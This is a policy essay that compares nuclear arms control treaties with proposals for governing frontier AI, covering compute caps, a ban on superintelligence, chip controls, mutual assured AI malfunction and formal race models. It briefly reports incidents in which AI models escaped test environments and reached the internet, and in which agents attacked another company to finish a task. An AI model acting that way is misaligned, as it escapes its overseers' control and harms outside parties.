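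START I, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. For verification, it counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, however many it actually carried. The two countries exchanged the locations of their weapons and nearly all the data their missiles transmitted in test flights.

New START replaced it in 2011, and its limits took full effect in 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could have 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The last limit made it harder to keep spare launchers ready for a sudden expansion.

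Verification combined several kinds of evidence. The parties exchanged lists of their weapons, including the number of warheads on individual missiles, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that the Americans could follow it by satellite. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at operational bases, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

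The count was deliberately rough in places. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20, so a fleet of 50 bombers added 50 to the total but could deliver 800 to 1,000. The treaty did not limit or track warheads in storage.

Both governments could accept these gaps because neither needed an exact count to be safe. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States, argued that verification was good enough if it exposed any militarily significant violation in time for an effective response. A country facing 1,550 warheads could not escape retaliation by hiding an extra 50 of its own. As in the two-state example, a state gained little more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so even a modest chance of detection was enough to deter cheating.

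AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons if one secret project could give a state a decisive lead. Inspectors would then have to find nearly every violation before the project was finished. If progress from a secret run were gradual and rivals could catch up, the verification standard used for nuclear weapons would be much closer to sufficient.

### Where the regimes failed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let in inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, and US satellite images pointed to undeclared waste sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and reactors, and left the treaty in 2003 after that deal broke down. It tested a bomb in 2006.

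Inspectors found the discrepancy within a year, so the failure was mainly one of enforcement. No government was willing to risk a war in Korea over it, and China shielded North Korea from the heaviest sanctions. The NPT also made leaving easy, since a member need only give three months' notice and cite "extraordinary events".

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such sales. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main restriction, which gave India access to civilian nuclear trade while it kept its weapons. As with the American exemption from the minimum tax, a state that was important enough got better terms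 by staying out.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed in a different way, because it had no inspections. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and so had less reason to insist on verification. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

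Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its biodefence work without catching determined cheats. AI companies and their governments could make the same argument. But AI is easier to verify than biology as long as frontier training needs a very large building full of specialised chips, as it does now. A biological weapons laboratory is small and resembles a vaccine laboratory.

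The INF Treaty worked for about two decades. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019. On-site inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so neither side could send inspectors to settle the argument. Washington also had reason to leave because China, which was not a party, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

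New START deteriorated in stages before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The parties had already used the single five-year extension the treaty allowed. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

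No treaty has replaced New START. On the day it expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking. Seven months after the expiry, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control treaties.

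Trump wants China included in a nuclear arms agreement. China refuses because its arsenal is a fraction of the size of the American and Russian ones, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). The United States and Russia could accept limits because their arsenals were roughly equal. A third state that is catching up would have to accept having a smaller arsenal or persuade the leaders to reduce theirs to its size. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would face the same problem with the next country to approach the frontier.

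### How much the treaties achieved

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2026 there are nine. The United States and Russia each went from around 12,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War to 1,550 deployed, according to Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

The treaties deserve only part of the credit. Japan and West Germany had less need for a bomb because they had American protection. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to abandon weapons programmes even though both had signed the NPT. For many other countries a bomb was expensive and of doubtful use. The deepest cuts in the superpowers' arsenals came as the Cold War was ending, when both governments wanted to spend less on weapons.

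Some of those cuts did not need a treaty. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and both largely did so without a negotiated text or inspections. But outsiders have never been able to confirm how many of these weapons Russia kept, whereas they could count the weapons covered by START I and New START. South Africa also dismantled its six bombs for its own reasons, but it then joined the NPT in 1991, which let inspectors check its account of what it had made.

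This suggests that the treaties helped preserve restraint that governments already wanted, by showing each that the others were complying, but did relatively little to make governments want it. An AI treaty could do the same for two governments that both wanted to slow down but feared being cheated, though it would probably not persuade a government that expected to win the AI race.

A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, attributes the avoidance of nuclear disaster to a mixture of statecraft, luck and sometimes very narrow margins. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Arms limits had not prevented that danger, because both sides still had enough weapons to destroy each other. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that the limits made the world safe.

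### An agency like the IAEA

The most familiar proposal is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, noted in 2023 that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had expressed support for such a body. The Elders, a group of former leaders, called for an international AI safety body the same year. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson objected in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* that the commitments governments and companies had made at the summit were still voluntary.

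*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018.

The OPCW is in some ways a better precedent than the IAEA, because the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member, including the great powers. OPCW inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but later investigations found that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

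The IAEA's routine inspections are aimed at states that have promised not to build bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian facilities they choose. An exact copy for AI would send inspectors to countries with no frontier developer and largely exempt the United States and China, where most of the risk arises. Like the IAEA, the agency would also have to refer serious violations to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

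An AI agency might still be useful before the leading states accept limits. The IAEA existed for 13 years before the NPT took effect and gave it its main task. An AI agency could likewise spend its first years training inspectors and agreeing on how to count compute. Its supporters should describe it as preparation for an agreement, since it would have no limits to enforce until states reached one.

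### A non-proliferation bargain over chips

Under an AI version of the NPT, most countries would promise not to build frontier systems and would accept inspections. In exchange, the states that control the technology would supply them with advanced chips or access to AI models, and would withhold both from countries that refused.

Some proposals adopt only the restrictive half of the NPT's bargain. A strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, summarised by the Center for AI Safety, includes a non-proliferation policy that would secure chips, information and AI systems to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. This resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the NPT, because it promises nothing in return to countries that go without those capabilities.

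*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to non-members would be refused by default. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, with every sale needing approval from the United States and China. These stricter rules are meant to guard against a country joining, building up a chip industry and then leaving. A chip factory would remain useful to that country for many years, whereas chips are typically obsolete after a few.

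The NPT offers a precedent for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is recognised as a state by few governments. Taiwan is not a member of the treaty, yet it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. MIRI's researchers propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

States would be harder to persuade to accept this bargain than the nuclear one. A country without nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power and trade freely, but one without frontier AI might fall behind in most industries and would depend on foreign suppliers that could cut it off. The side payment would therefore have to be much larger than help with reactors, and recipients would need some assurance that it would continue. China, whose membership matters most after that of the United States, is also developing its own chips, which makes the promise of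 foreign ones a weaker inducement.

### A ban on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposals would prohibit superintelligence everywhere. In MIRI's draft, the most detailed of these, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that other states could later join, and a technical body led by a director-general would run inspections. The ban would last until researchers could show that superintelligent systems were safe, which the drafters think might take decades.

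The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, use only approved methods, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

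The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train good models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The drafters set the limit low because they expect better algorithms to get more out of each operation. They also allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

To enforce these limits, states would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster could do little harm with 2025 methods.

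That would not stay true if research continued. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what once took 10^24, and 16 chips could complete that smaller run in a week. The draft therefore also bans research on more efficient training and better AI chips. It cites American secrecy laws on nuclear research as a precedent, but those laws covered a field that began largely inside a secret government programme. Much AI research is already public, and people in many countries know how to do it.

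The inspection rules have a weakness that the nuclear treaties avoided. A party that suspects a hidden site can request a "challenge inspection", and the host must grant access within 24 hours of its approval. But approval requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under New START, neither side could veto a routine inspection, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The two countries would still have inspectors at declared sites and their own intelligence services, but a negotiator would probably want to rewrite the approval clause.

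The draft would let states act in self-defence, pre-emptively if necessary, against a state that persisted in developing superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is explicit that members might have to use military force. It argues that this has worked before with nuclear weapons, citing the American bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The strikes damaged the plants, but Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which left inspectors knowing less about what remained. Nobody has tried such a strike on a state with a large nuclear arsenal, and both of the leading states in AI have one.

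Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a shorter case for a ban. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, he compares the industry behind advanced AI to the large and traceable process of making nuclear weapons. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one Dutch company builds the machines to print them, and satellites can see the data centres. He wants countries to agree on a prohibition under a "trust but verify" regime and to use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone trying to evade it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, from September, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

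Miotti responds to doubts about feasibility by noting that people once had the same doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop states from building it, and the record on building nuclear weapons is worse than the record on using them. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have all built bombs since the NPT opened for signature, and Israel either did too or, as many historians believe, already had one. The world has survived this so far, but MIRI's researchers believe that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so on their view a ban would have to work better than the NPT ever has.

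They also recognise that their treaty would forbid something that does not yet exist, whereas the NPT limits the spread of an existing weapon. Their closest precedent is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before any army had used such lasers widely. The lasers offered no great economic or military advantage, so states gave up little by banning them.

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons as a category error. Even if the comparison holds, a ban depends on Miotti's claim that it is in no country's interest for anyone, itself included, to develop a technology that could overpower every government. If leaders believed that, the two-state game would change, because neither state would expect to gain by racing while the other held back. MIRI concedes in its draft that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough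 to agree to a halt. Governments had seen at Hiroshima what the bomb could do before they negotiated over it, and they still took more than 20 years to agree on the NPT.

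## The case against borrowing from past regimes

Some critics doubt that nuclear arms control can serve as a template for AI because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian translation, argues that the use of the bomb in 1945 turned fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have recently disclosed that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The incidents alarmed Washington but caused no large-scale damage, so the essay expresses doubt that they will sustain public pressure for lasting oversight. It concludes that AI resembles no earlier technology and needs its own system, which governments should build before a disaster forces them to.

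Other critics object that supporters of a treaty pick their precedents from the treaties that worked. Still others argue that the United States would do better to stay ahead of its rivals than to agree on restraint with them. These objections are independent, so someone could think that AI is very like nuclear technology and still prefer that the United States stay ahead.

### A general-purpose technology in private hands

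A treaty needs a way to distinguish what it limits from what stays legal. The Montreal Protocol could list the chemicals it restricted, and nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. This distinction is much harder to make for AI, because a model that finds a software flaw for the owner to fix can find the same flaw for an attacker.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes the fullest case against such borrowing. Nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly as a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every industry, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. AI's strategic value also grows gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner.

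Their most practical point is that the inputs to AI are harder to control than those to nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. On their view, chip controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it. If free models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most commercial, military and criminal purposes, states will have little need for the controlled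 chips.

This is a strong argument against a treaty meant to keep AI in general out of some countries' hands. It is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, since such a limit is not meant to prevent fraud or improve logistics. Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Most supporters of a ban on superintelligence want it because of that possibility, so part of this dispute is about forecasts and would remain without the analogies.

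The other half of the objection is that companies develop frontier AI, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the security magazine War on the Rocks, compares the two using the American military's idea of "surety", which means that weapons are safe, secure and under control. Nuclear-armed states take extensive steps to keep custody of their weapons, but an AI company makes money by getting its models to as many users as it can. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that would help them finish their task. Gibbons takes this as evidence that surety is much harder to achieve for AI.

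She also compares the people who control nuclear weapons with those who control AI models. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but is chosen by voters, can be impeached by Congress, and commands officers who can refuse an unlawful order. The executives who decide whether to release a model answer to investors and shareholders. A government would therefore need authority over its AI companies before it could promise other governments anything about how those companies will behave. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that this domestic work is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

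Private ownership is probably the weaker half of the objection. The producers of CFCs were private companies, and so are most of the multinationals that pay the minimum tax. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, draws the opposite conclusion from the contrast with nuclear weapons. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he points out that governments do not let companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and argues that they should not leave AI almost unregulated if it is comparably dangerous. On this view, private control of AI is a policy that governments could change.

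Horowitz and Kahn still accept some precedents. They recommend the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, among others, as models for managing technology that is already widely available. These models suit safety standards better than limits on development. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) also considers traditional arms control ill-suited to highly general AI. It proposes an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, but that same generality makes the distinction difficult.

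### Which treaties get cited

Suppose rival states have made 40 attempts to restrain something valuable, and 10 succeeded. If eight of the 10 successes and 24 of the 30 failures had a panel of expert advisers, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, so we can't use the presence of a panel to predict whether an attempt will succeed. Anyone who studied only the successes would miss this and think that panels matter.

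The numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Supporters of an AI treaty mostly cite regimes that lasted, and Greenspon acknowledged the same bias in his own sample. They less often mention these attempts:

| Attempt | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration on gas, 1899 | Ban projectiles designed to spread poison gas | Both sides used gas on a large scale in the First World War |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Cap the battleships of five naval powers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later |
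| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | Reduce national armaments | Germany walked out, and the talks produced no treaty |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ban all nuclear tests | Never entered into force, though few states have tested since |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Cut rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions | The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew |

Kyoto is the most instructive because it resembled Montreal in many ways. Governments had agreed a framework convention first, an international panel of scientists advised them, and the protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrial countries that produced a set share of that group's emissions. It also treated poorer countries more leniently. Global emissions nevertheless kept rising. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they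 rose instead, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a deeper cut in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by not taking part in that period.

The Kyoto Protocol shows that a framework convention, expert advice, a ratification threshold and extra time for poorer countries are not enough to make a treaty work. Kyoto lacked Montreal's trade measure, but it also lacked cheap substitutes for what it restricted, and comparing the two treaties cannot show which absence did more damage. Separating the two effects would take other cases, such as a treaty with a trade measure but no cheap substitutes.

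A fair sample would include every serious attempt by rival states to restrain a technology or activity that brought them power or wealth, whatever the outcome. Some attempts, such as the Baruch Plan, ended without an agreement, and others produced treaties that never took effect or that members broke. The sample would also include restraint without a treaty, such as the withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. For each case, a researcher would need to know how much the governments wanted to pursue the restricted activity, because governments are more willing to sign treaties that ask little of them. Statistical studies of treaties try to correct for this. Agreements that nobody proposed because they looked hopeless leave few records, so even a careful sample would probably make treaties look more successful than they are.

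The nuclear case has the same problem, because people can credit the NPT with restraint that had other causes. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article, in Minval's translation, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear programmes after democratic transitions turned their foreign policy towards regional cooperation.

Selection bias weakens claims about how often treaties work more than claims about how a particular treaty worked. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon after it offered them money, which is informative however many other treaties failed. But someone who argues that states could restrain themselves again because they have done so before needs to say how often they tried. So does a skeptic who cites only Kyoto and the Biological Weapons Convention.

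### Keeping a lead

A government might accept that treaties can work and still prefer to stay ahead in AI. Comparisons with nuclear weapons can also support that preference. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says the US government's declared aim is also to win the race.

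The argument for leadership rests on what a rival could do if it developed advanced AI first. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side launches a nuclear attack because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes this as a limit on great-power conflict since the late 1950s. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that advanced AI might end this deterrence by locating all of an enemy's weapons at once, disabling the networks that control them or improving missile defences. Some theorists think that the first country with these abilities would have unprecedented power to coerce others. If they are right, a country that came second could lose its independence.

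A lead also gives a country time. If the United States is twelve months ahead, it can spend six of them testing a dangerous system and still be first. If it pauses under an agreement and China continues in secret, the United States could lose its whole lead before discovering the violation. Supporters of leadership add that the same terms would constrain the United States more than China, because American journalists, courts and employees would be more likely to expose cheating. A leader can also negotiate later, when it has more to offer.

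All of this assumes that the leader can stay ahead long enough to use its lead. Two studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) give some reason to doubt that. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. He expects that important AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind and very little time for safety work. Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that they are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In their model, spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

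A lead large enough to threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent creates a different danger, since it gives the rival a reason to act before it loses that deterrent. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the AI race may resemble Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather race than be the only one to hold back, but in Chicken both racing is the worst outcome for each, so a state would hold back if it were sure the other would race. Each state therefore tries to look as if it will never hold back, which can lead to both racing even though neither wanted that.

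### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to turn this danger into a source of stability. Alongside non-proliferation and American competitiveness, their 2025 strategy relies on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a form of deterrence that they adapted from mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A state begins a project that might give it superintelligence before anyone else.
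2. Its rivals expect to suffer whether or not the project goes to plan. If it does, its owner could dominate them, and if the owner loses control of the system, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals threaten to stop the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and bomb it as a last resort.
4. The threat is believable because frontier data centres are large, conspicuous and easy to damage.
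5. Each state expects its own project to be sabotaged, so none makes the attempt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this already describes relations between the AI powers. It recommends that governments make deterrence more reliable by telling one another how they would escalate, and less dangerous by building data centres far from cities.

In the two-state game, a state's payoff was 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing. If the threatened sabotage has a probability s of reducing the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, the expected payoff from racing alone is 4 − 2s. Mutual restraint is then better for that state if s is more than one-half.

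The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose a state left behind gets a payoff of 1, and sabotage works half the time, raising the payoff to 2 when it succeeds. An attack then gains the state 0.5 on average. If war would lower its payoff by 20, it would attack only if the chance of war were below 2.5 per cent. If it instead expects being left behind to be a disaster, with a payoff of −10, sabotage gains it 6 on average, and it would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of war. MAIM therefore works only between governments that believe superintelligence is possible and would be decisive. These governments would also be the most likely to want a treaty.

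A common criticism of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that it has no clear trigger. Under mutual assured destruction, a state responds after a missile launch, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, it has to attack before its rival succeeds, without knowing exactly when ordinary commercial development has become a bid for dominance. It could start a conflict over a normal product, or wait until the rival has already succeeded. The threat is also weaker if developers can spread training over many sites or get most of their progress from better algorithms. Destroying a data centre would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who built it.

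A further problem is that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires data centres to remain vulnerable, whereas nuclear deterrence became steadier as each side learned to protect its weapons from a first strike. A state that buries or disperses its data centres weakens MAIM and gives its rival a reason to strike before the work is finished. A nuclear-armed state might also treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

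Defenders can fairly reply that a threat need not be certain to deter, and that governments probably already spy on one another's AI companies. But the remedies for MAIM's weaknesses look a lot like arms control. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, be able to see each other's largest projects and perhaps promise to leave their data centres exposed. Washington and Moscow made a similar promise in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting their missile defences so that both would remain open to retaliation. Deterrence could give states a reason to keep an AI agreement, but they would probably still have to negotiate one.

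### Uses of precedent that need less similarity

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, answers critics of the nuclear analogy by examining how researchers use it. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that linked AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked their reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, institutions or theory, including the wider Cold War rivalry. She excluded those that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works by subject into early attempts to control a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

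Hatz finds that many of these works do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Some use the nuclear case as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They add that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb. Other works borrow concepts, as MAIM does.

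Precedents can also lead people to take more options seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe show that between 1944 and 1951 officials considered plans for international control that would normally have seemed naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for AI, and also propose an "NPT+" that would combine limited proliferation of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of its benefits for other countries.

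Hatz is right that a list of differences does not make a precedent useless. But a precedent can serve as a warning about AI only if the two cases are similar in some way. The Baruch Plan, for instance, would be much less relevant if the two leading countries in AI were equally advanced.

Borrowed concepts need testing as well. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) draws on nuclear deterrence and relies on the threat of attacks on essential AI infrastructure. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues also start from nuclear deterrence, but they suggest that states threaten retaliation against anyone who carries out such attacks. Nuclear theory supplied the vocabulary for both proposals, but it cannot settle which would make the world safer. The history of radical plans is even weaker evidence. It shows that governments can discuss international control, but the plans of the 1940s all failed.

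The review has a selection problem of its own. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or did not examine a nuclear case closely, which may have excluded some of the people who saw least to learn from the comparison. She shows how researchers use the analogy, but not that it has improved their advice. She also reports their caution that there is only one nuclear history, which nobody can rerun with different choices.

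Her defence therefore works best for modest uses of precedent, such as borrowing a voting rule from the Montreal Protocol or learning from the IAEA's mistakes in Iraq. The general-purpose objection is still a strong argument against copying a whole regime, and the selection objection is still a strong argument against predicting success from a few famous treaties. Neither objection rules out a newly designed agreement.

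Past treaties don't address the argument for leadership in AI, which is about whether restraint is desirable at all. A government that expects to win, and to be safe when it does, has little reason to care which treaty an AI agreement resembles. Changing its mind would require showing that its lead is shorter, or winning more dangerous, than it thinks.

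## Do the leading states and companies want restraint?

Optimists about an AI agreement think the United States and China are in an assurance game, because a disaster would strike both. Pessimists think the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would use the other's restraint to pull ahead.

Public statements rarely settle this, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (by 3 to 2 in the two-state example). Either kind of government could sincerely propose that everyone slow down. The two kinds differ in what they would do if their rival did slow down, and neither government has yet faced that choice.

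### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to be first to develop transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

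*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) highlights the model's assumption that a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1, and doesn't mind who wins if e is 0.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore overtakes if es is greater than d, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety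 level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

Extra competitors make a disaster more likely because the best two teams are usually closer in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster when both enmity and the maximum capability are 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know every capability |
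|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In the model, teams that know how they compare take more risks on average than teams that know nothing, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. The teams learn how strong their rivals are but have no agreement to verify, so the result doesn't count against the United States and China checking whether each is keeping a promise. Governments could also share methods of testing AI systems without revealing how capable their best systems were.

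In this model, choices depend on e, the share of the prize that a loser misses. The prize's absolute size doesn't affect them, because a disaster destroys the prize as well. If a winner had credibly promised to share its gains, e would be lower and the leader could take more care.

*Racing to the Precipice* treats the race as a single choice, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who compete over many rounds. Careful developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly than careless ones. If the race will end soon, developers who ignore safety win out. If the end is far off, developers who take precautions as long as others do can keep the race safe, even if carelessness is hard to monitor. However, a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that cut corners, which makes caution more attractive than it would be if a rival's mistake could also hurt a careful developer.

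*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This is bleaker than the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which states that expect enough harm pause out of self-interest. A huge danger can fail to deter a state if holding back would not make the disaster less likely. Suppose a disaster would cause each state a loss of 1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening whichever state builds the system. Holding back leaves the expected loss at 100, so even a prize of 5 makes racing worthwhile. But if holding back lowered the chance of disaster by a single percentage point, it would reduce the expected loss by 10, which is more than the prize.

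So a government that takes the danger seriously may still race if it thinks its own restraint would change nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that restraint would make a difference, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. Whether they are right about the United States and China depends partly on how each government interprets the other's intentions, which diplomacy can affect.

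### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

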